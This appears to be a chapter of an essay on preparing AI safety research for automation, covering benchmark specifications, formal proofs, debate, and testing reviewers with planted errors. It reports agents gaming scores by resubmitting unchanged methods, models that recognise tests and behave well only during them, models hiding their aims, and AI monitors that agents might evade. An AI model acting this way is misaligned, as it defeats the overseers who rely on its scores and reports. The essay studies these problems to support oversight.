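The score would also mislead if it compared the model's statements with the facts instead of with the model's beliefs. A model this small has many false beliefs, so agents could raise the score by teaching it facts without making it less willing to deceive. MASK avoids this problem but creates another, because a model that gives vague answers to neutral questions has no clear belief to contradict. One of the human proposals therefore included a check that the model hadn't started to hedge.

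The list of forbidden shortcuts can also rule out good research. In another experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues allowed only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The agents could build any training examples, but their best method closed only 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when they could use any training method. Forbidding ways of getting a false success is safer than forbidding whole types of method.

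### When there is no good score

Some important questions have no benchmark. For example, a laboratory might want to know which dangerous tendencies its next model could have that current tests would miss. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on earlier generations of models to predict the failures of the next one. People can prepare much of this task even though they can't fully score the answer.

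The data would be the training methods, abilities and known failures of each earlier generation. The safety team's predictions before each release could serve as a baseline, if anyone wrote them down. As a partial measure, agents could receive only what people knew before an earlier release and try to predict the failures found afterwards. If they predicted six of eight failures, they would score 75%. The specification would have to limit the agents to perhaps 20 predictions, because a list of 500 might include all eight by luck.

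The test should also use failures that nobody has published, because if the agents' training data described the old failures, they could recall them instead of predicting them. The budget might be 1,000 agent-hours, and the agents would stop when that time ran out because there is no reliable score that could show when progress has leveled off. The results would be used to decide which new tests to build before the next model is ready.

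Preparation can't provide a score for failures that people never noticed, so an agent that correctly predicted one would get no credit. Success on old models also may not carry over to a new kind of model. People would have to judge the final list, which makes this a hard-to-supervise task. But they can decide beforehand who will judge it and what each prediction must contain, such as the situation in which the behavior would appear and an experiment that could reveal it. A good prediction then supplies most of the specification for an ordinary scored task.

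### Hobbhahn's case for starting now

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, argued for this kind of preparation in April 2025. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he writes that a period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI turns out well or badly. Work done beforehand would leave people more time for decisions during that period. He also thinks that just asking a powerful AI system to "solve alignment" is a bad plan, partly because the request is vague and people would struggle to judge the answer.

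Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI systems carry out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which they also come up with the ideas. He thought many safety pipelines were ready for automation in 2025 but doubted that the models of the time could do research. The two Anthropic studies have since shown that agents can do research on scored tasks.

Hobbhahn proposes pipelines in four areas. For evaluations, agents would build and improve complex test scenarios, perhaps a million of them, while people decided which threats to cover. For red-teaming, thousands of agents would attack a model continuously and learn its weaknesses. For monitoring, developers would train a monitor against a model that repeatedly attempts to evade it while carrying out harmless stand-ins for harmful acts. For interpretability, AI systems would label the features that researchers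 find inside a model and check whether the labels fit. He expects less from pipelines in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that outperform people, because progress there depends more on new concepts. In such fields, he recommends writing well-scoped projects in advance and working out how to evaluate new methods.

Ideally, a team could plug a new model into these pipelines on the day it arrives. A team that wanted to use it as a monitor, for example, would already have tests for whether it colludes with the systems it watches, hides its abilities or is badly misaligned. If the model passed, it could start work on the prepared tasks immediately. But a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, so Hobbhahn wants ways to measure or reduce that awareness before people rely on alignment tests.

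He also asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing into predictable improvements. To find out, he suggests funding small organisations with about $2.5 million each, of which $400,000 would pay for a series of runs that each cost twice as much as the last. The results would help laboratories set computing budgets. If results on a task stop improving after a $25,000 run, the laboratory can use its chips for something else during the window.

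A commenter on Hobbhahn's post who was trying to found such an organisation estimated that setting up the infrastructure could take more than two years. If that is even roughly right, a laboratory that waits for the window to open before it starts will be far too late.

### Specifications that go out of date

Preparation may be wasted if models change too much. Hobbhahn himself expects AI systems as capable as top safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. Chen and colleagues note that benchmark tasks need to be reselected as they become easier for models. Lists of failed methods can also mislead. In the April study, approaches that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones.

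But the parts of a specification go out of date at different speeds. A question about deception and the decision that depends on it could stay the same for years, while the benchmark might last only one generation of models. A laboratory can rerun the benchmarks and baselines whenever it gets a new model and replace any test that falls outside the range 0.05 to 0.9. Another reader of Hobbhahn's post suggested giving each measure a version number so nobody compares scores from different versions by accident.

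Hobbhahn argues for preparing anyway because even a lead of a few months would let each model help make the next one safer. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests a compromise for projects that involve a lot of engineering: write detailed plans now and leave the work to later agents. It quotes an optimistic scenario from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which AI makes work three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. Greenblatt thinks delays in adopting the systems, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might remove half the benefit, leaving about six extra years' worth of progress. If so, preparation that recovered a tenth of the loss would add about seven months of work at the old pace.

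### Easy measures and important problems

A stock of ready specifications could also draw agents toward the wrong problems, because agents would work on whatever was ready, and the easiest tasks to prepare are those with an obvious score. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* describes how this happened in interpretability without AI labor. Researchers could explain 40–60% of a behavior, by a standard measure, and get interesting results, although useful explanations may need to reach 99%. This made the field seem closer to its goal than it was, even though the work wasn't wrong. According to the post, AI companies will also probably direct most of the AI labor, which would favor problems that are easy to explain to their staff.

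*Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, an earlier project to collect concrete tasks, raises a related objection. If AI can automate 70% of alignment research but can't help with the other 30%, that 30% is still a bottleneck. If those percentages are shares of research time, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to about 3.3 times.

Wen and colleagues reply that handing well-specified problems to agents frees people for the vaguer ones. Carlsmith adds that automated experiments could help people learn to judge conceptual research. Both replies are reasonable, but they assume that the laboratory gives people that time. Agents working on scored tasks steadily produce results for people to check, and the checking could easily occupy everyone who was supposed to be free. A laboratory would have to reserve some of its people and computing for unscored questions before the window opens.

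The team can also rank specifications by the decisions they inform instead of by how soon they are ready. Before giving agents another interpretability task, for instance, it would have to write down what it could safely do with a 60% explanation of a model's behavior that it couldn't do without one. If nobody can think of anything, the task can wait, even if it scores well.

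## Preparing ways to check AI-produced research

A laboratory with hundreds of prepared tasks will soon have more results than people can read. It can also prepare checks in advance, but the right check depends on the kind of result. Researchers can retest a benchmark score on new data, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check a judgement such as whether the next AI system is safe to release.

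### Checks on scored results

A high score can mislead in several ways, so Chen and colleagues built several checks into their August 2026 study. They kept one benchmark secret from the agents to test whether a method worked beyond the benchmarks the agents were tuning it on. The agents' instructions never mentioned the secret benchmark, and the operating system blocked access to its data, so the secrecy didn't depend on the agents obeying a rule.

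A held-out test loses some of its value each time someone uses it to make a choice. For each failure, Chen and colleagues ran further trials on whichever leading method had the best held-out score. Luck may have contributed to that score, so they treated the Petri audits, which they had not used to choose the method, as the final test. A laboratory that plans many rounds of research needs several held-out tests and should decide beforehand which one to save for the end.

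Luck also inflates the best score in a long search. The simplest remedy is to train the leading methods again with different random seeds and count only the new scores. At half an hour per run, testing ten methods three more times takes 15 hours on one chip, or half an hour on 30 chips. Reruns would also remove most of the benefit of resubmitting an unchanged method, the most common cheat in the study. One agent described resubmitting in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A stricter check is to have another team write its own code from the written description alone, which can expose mistakes in the original program.

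A rerun can't show whether an agent has explained its method honestly. The system required each agent to write down its method, its reasons for trying it, and the details of the data and training before it trained a model. The system froze this description and later published it with the score, so the agent couldn't invent a better reason after seeing the result. Freezing one description doesn't reveal how many other methods the agent tried, so a laboratory also has to record every attempt.

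AI monitors then examined the code before it could run. One looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as benchmark data or answers copied from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the frozen description, and rejected the method if the program did something materially different or if the description left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Each approval covered one exact version of the code, so an agent that changed anything had to apply again.

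This comparison addresses a common problem, since most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* didn't match their own code. But the monitor that looked for shortcuts ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Using another company's model as the monitor would reduce that risk.

The Petri audits helped because they put the trained models in new situations. A model that had only learned the format of a benchmark would probably do no better in a five-turn conversation with an AI auditor. But an audit stops being an independent check once agents optimise for it. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, Petri supplied the score it was optimising, so anyone repeating that experiment should hold back a different audit until the end.

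Most of these checks use computing power instead of people's time, so a laboratory can run more of them by adding chips. People can then use their limited time to check the few methods that pass.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can do much more of the checking. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can confirm that each one follows from what came before. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the author was careful or even honest. People only have to check that the theorem as written in Lean means what they intended.

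OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026, was a large test of this approach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

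OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, so a single mistake affected three results that a reader might have counted as separate. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure includes only the problems people had found so far.

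Many of the results still have no formal proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that about a third had one. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results did, citing OpenAI's repository. OpenAI had promised to add formal proofs over time, which may explain the difference. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

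Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. These would help readers judge the successes. Suppose a model correctly solves 333 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 1% of the rest. It then has 370 apparent successes, of which 37, or 10%, are false. Formalising the proofs would expose the errors, but a reader of the unformalised manuscripts would have to find them one at a time.

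No outside mathematician seems to have publicly confirmed any of the unformalised results by late November. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs. But Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that OpenAI consulted the group about how to release the work, and that this didn't amount to an endorsement of the proofs.

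Researchers had already used one unchecked AI result in their work. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Kim said the result had simplified his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet.

Results with formal proofs won people's confidence much sooner. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "pretty sure" of the proof because it came with a Lean certificate, though apparently nobody had understood it (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

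A later OpenAI result shows how people and computers can divide the checking. On October 26 the company announced a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether equations used throughout particle physics are mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on November 10, after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. The code is about a million lines long, and the written proof is 1,147 pages that the physicists "do not claim to fully understand". They needed only 15 days because Lean checked the steps of the proof.

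### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof it was translated from is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the same theorem. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

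Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. The researchers don't say the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even so, anyone who used the four-derivative bound in another project would be relying on something Lean hadn't checked.

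For safety research there is a larger gap, between the theorem and the real system. Suppose an AI agent proves that a sandbox program never opens a connection to the internet. The theorem applies only when the program runs with the right settings on machines that work as expected. Even with a flawless proof, a configuration error like the one behind OpenAI's September pause could let an agent out.

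A theorem that some training method prevents deception would need a formal definition of deception and an accurate description of the training. Lean can check the proof, but people would have to judge whether the definition and description match reality. Formal proof would therefore leave people with less to check, though what remained would probably be the hardest part.

Within those limits, AI has greatly increased how much mathematics people can check. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta's attempt in May 2026 to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. Anthropic's researchers say that by November the same job took 30 hours. If a safety question has a useful mathematical form, a laboratory can use computing power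 to do much of the checking.

### Debate and smaller judgements

An overall safety assessment depends on many judgements that no program can settle. One proposed aid is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Debate works only if a bad argument has a weak point that the opposing system can find and show to the judge.

Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten. A person checking the whole argument would have to judge 1,000 claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the opponent picks one claim at each level that it thinks is false, so the judge has to settle only one of the 1,000.

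A laboratory can also split a judgement without a debate, by having different people judge the parts and combining their answers. Both methods require the parts to be easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues aren't sure that this is true in alignment research. For example, one person might have to judge how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next full-sized system, and experts could easily disagree about that.

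Combining the answers is also difficult. In a debate about a proof, the conclusion follows if every step is true, but safety evidence consists of probabilities that depend on one another. Reviewers can therefore judge every test correctly and still overlook a blind spot that the tests share.

Studying tests in pairs can miss a correlation among their errors. Suppose each of three tests misses 10% of misaligned systems, and any two of them both miss 1%, as independent tests would. If all three were independent, they would all miss the same 0.1% of systems, but the real figure could be as high as 1%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of studies can be correlated in this way even when no two of them are.

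They conclude that existing versions of debate and similar methods don't handle correlated evidence well enough. They mention Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These maps help people account for the dependencies they know about, but leave out any that nobody has noticed.

They also suggest reducing the number of results reviewers have to combine. An agent would design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, and its score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. The new studies could still repeat a mistake that ran through all the old ones.

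### Training on tasks that people can check

A laboratory could train AI systems on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, instead of improving people's judgement. For example, it might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. The tasks are similar, and a system that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest.

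However, the training is only as good as the existing tests. If those tests can't distinguish an honest model from one that recognises when it is being tested, the system could predict their results perfectly and learn little about honesty. Measuring whether the skill has carried over to a new test is also circular, because people must already be able to judge that test.

AI systems have become good at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues don't count this as evidence that skills carry over to work that is hard to supervise, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers can train on those judgements.

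The results so far give little reason for confidence. Bowkis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that considerable effort had produced minimal progress in training agents for hard-to-supervise tasks. The April 2026 weak-to-strong study offers some indirect evidence, since one of the two methods tested on new tasks didn't carry over to code. People could measure that failure because they had the right answers, which they wouldn't have for a hard-to-supervise task.

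Before a window opens, a laboratory can test debate by measuring whether non-experts reach the experts' answer more often after watching one, much as Carlsmith would test checking methods on string theory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how agents handle correlated evidence by asking them to predict sets of interdependent events, then comparing the predictions with what happened. An agent that treated these events as independent would do badly, which would be a good reason not to let it assemble a safety assessment.

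### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A laboratory can also test how well its own reviewers catch errors by planting some in papers, as Litvak did with AI reviewers. It would mix the altered papers with ordinary ones, and the reviewers could be people, AI systems or teams of both.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are wrong and reviewers never reject sound work. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they accept 20 wrong results and 900 sound ones, so 2.2% of the accepted results are wrong. If they catch only 20%, they accept 80 wrong results, and the share rises to 8.2%. The table also covers research in which 30% of the results are wrong, again with reviewers who never reject sound work.

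| Errors caught | Accepted results that are wrong, if 10% were wrong at first | If 30% were wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

After review, weaker research checked by good reviewers has nearly the same error rate as better research checked by poor reviewers (7.9% compared with 8.2%). A laboratory therefore needs to know the quality of the research as well as the share of errors its reviewers catch.

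A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If 10% of results were wrong before review, between 1.2% and 3.5% of the accepted results would then be wrong. Narrowing that range takes several hundred planted errors, and experts need time to make them convincing. The laboratory must also keep a secret list of the planted errors so that no altered paper ends up in later research.

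Planted errors can help estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 80% of the planted errors and 24 real ones, there were probably about 30 real errors, and about six remain. But this works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the 24 were just 20% of the real errors, there were 120, and 96 remain.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Real errors in AI research may well be harder to find than planted ones. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people miss, and a person planting errors can only plant ones they can imagine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. If a model writes a safety test, the model taking it might therefore recognise its origin from wording that no human reviewer would think to check.

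Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, looks for them. An AI would produce these errors, as it would in automated research, but they might not resemble honest mistakes, because a system hiding an error knows where it is and can word the surrounding text to conceal it. The exercise is probably a better test of how well reviewers catch sabotage than of how well they catch accidental errors.

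Real mistakes that were discovered later make a more realistic test. The startup Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers while doing so. A laboratory could give its reviewers the original papers and count how many of the errors they find, provided that the corrections weren't in any AI reviewer's training data.

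Axiom's errors were all minor and came from human mathematicians. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew are closer to what a laboratory needs, because an AI system wrote them and the mistake was serious. For safety research, the best collection of flawed results would come from the laboratory's own work. Whenever the laboratory discovers a serious error in a result it had accepted, it should save the version that reviewers approved and use it to test later reviewers. Such a collection grows slowly and leaves out errors that nobody has found.

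### Who should judge

Someone has to keep the secret tests and decide what to do after a bad result. The developer knows its models best and can start immediately, but it also gains from a favorable result. If its own staff control the planted errors, they may feel pressure to choose easy ones when a release is near.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release, but they depend on the developer for access. In September 2026, AI companies committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company. This could improve access, but access alone isn't enough. METR had to publish its Anthropic study without most of its best evidence, and when it disclosed weaknesses at OpenAI, it hadn't verified the company's repairs.

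An 11-week study like METR's at Anthropic would also take up most of a three-month window. Evaluators who want to influence decisions during the window need to settle their access, tests and right to publish before it opens. They should also agree in advance on who will verify fixes, because a developer in a hurry has little reason to wait for the evaluators to return.

OpenAI's mathematical results show that outsiders can sometimes check an answer but not how a model found it. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Engadget reports that OpenAI didn't release the prompts or how much computing it used on each problem, although its advisory group had recommended publishing such details. Sutherland would treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results. Anyone can run the published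 Lean proofs, but a government estimating how quickly AI can do research would need the missing details.

Governments could require the access that evaluators now have to negotiate, and they could block a release. They would need people who understand the research, and some already employ them. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, work at the UK's AI Security Institute. But a government may also want its country's companies to stay ahead, and officials could spend much of a short window disagreeing about a new model. Governments therefore seem better suited to setting the rules beforehand than to checking each result.

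Whoever makes the final judgement needs a specific argument to examine. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With a written safety case, an outsider can challenge a single assumption, for example that results from a small model apply to a large one. It won't include assumptions the writers didn't know they were making, which is a good reason to have people from outside the company look for them.

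### Whether trust takes months to build

If people can trust AI research only after watching it succeed for a long time, more computing can't replace extra months before the window. The strongest reason to believe this is that some errors take time to appear. OpenAI found the sign error in its manuscripts within a day, but its Hodge proof was still unchecked more than seven weeks after the release. If mistakes in some kind of research usually take three months to surface, nobody can know how reliable this month's work is until three months from now.

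When the right answers are available quickly, an AI system's track record can grow as fast as a laboratory can run tasks. A system that completes 300 independent tasks without a serious error has a serious error rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. With 300 agents working in parallel, a laboratory could complete 300 day-long tasks in a day. The calculation fails if the tasks all share a weakness, but running the same tasks over several months wouldn't fix that.

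Formal proof requires hardly any record. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had some problems at first and eventually grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that it was formally verified by computer in November 2026. This gave mathematicians a kind of certainty about the proof that 13 years of human reading had not.

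A record of good work also describes only the system that did it. If a laboratory replaces its research agents every two months, a six-month record is mostly about models it no longer uses. A model hiding its aims could build a good record on purpose.

A record of how well the checks work stays useful longer, and it does take calendar time to build. Suppose a laboratory's reviewers catch 80% of errors from one generation of models, 70% from the next and 60% from the one after that. The laboratory would have good reason to expect a lower rate for the fourth generation and to find better reviewers before relying on that generation's research. More computing power can't reveal the trend early, because the laboratory can't test its reviewers on a new model's errors until the model has made them.
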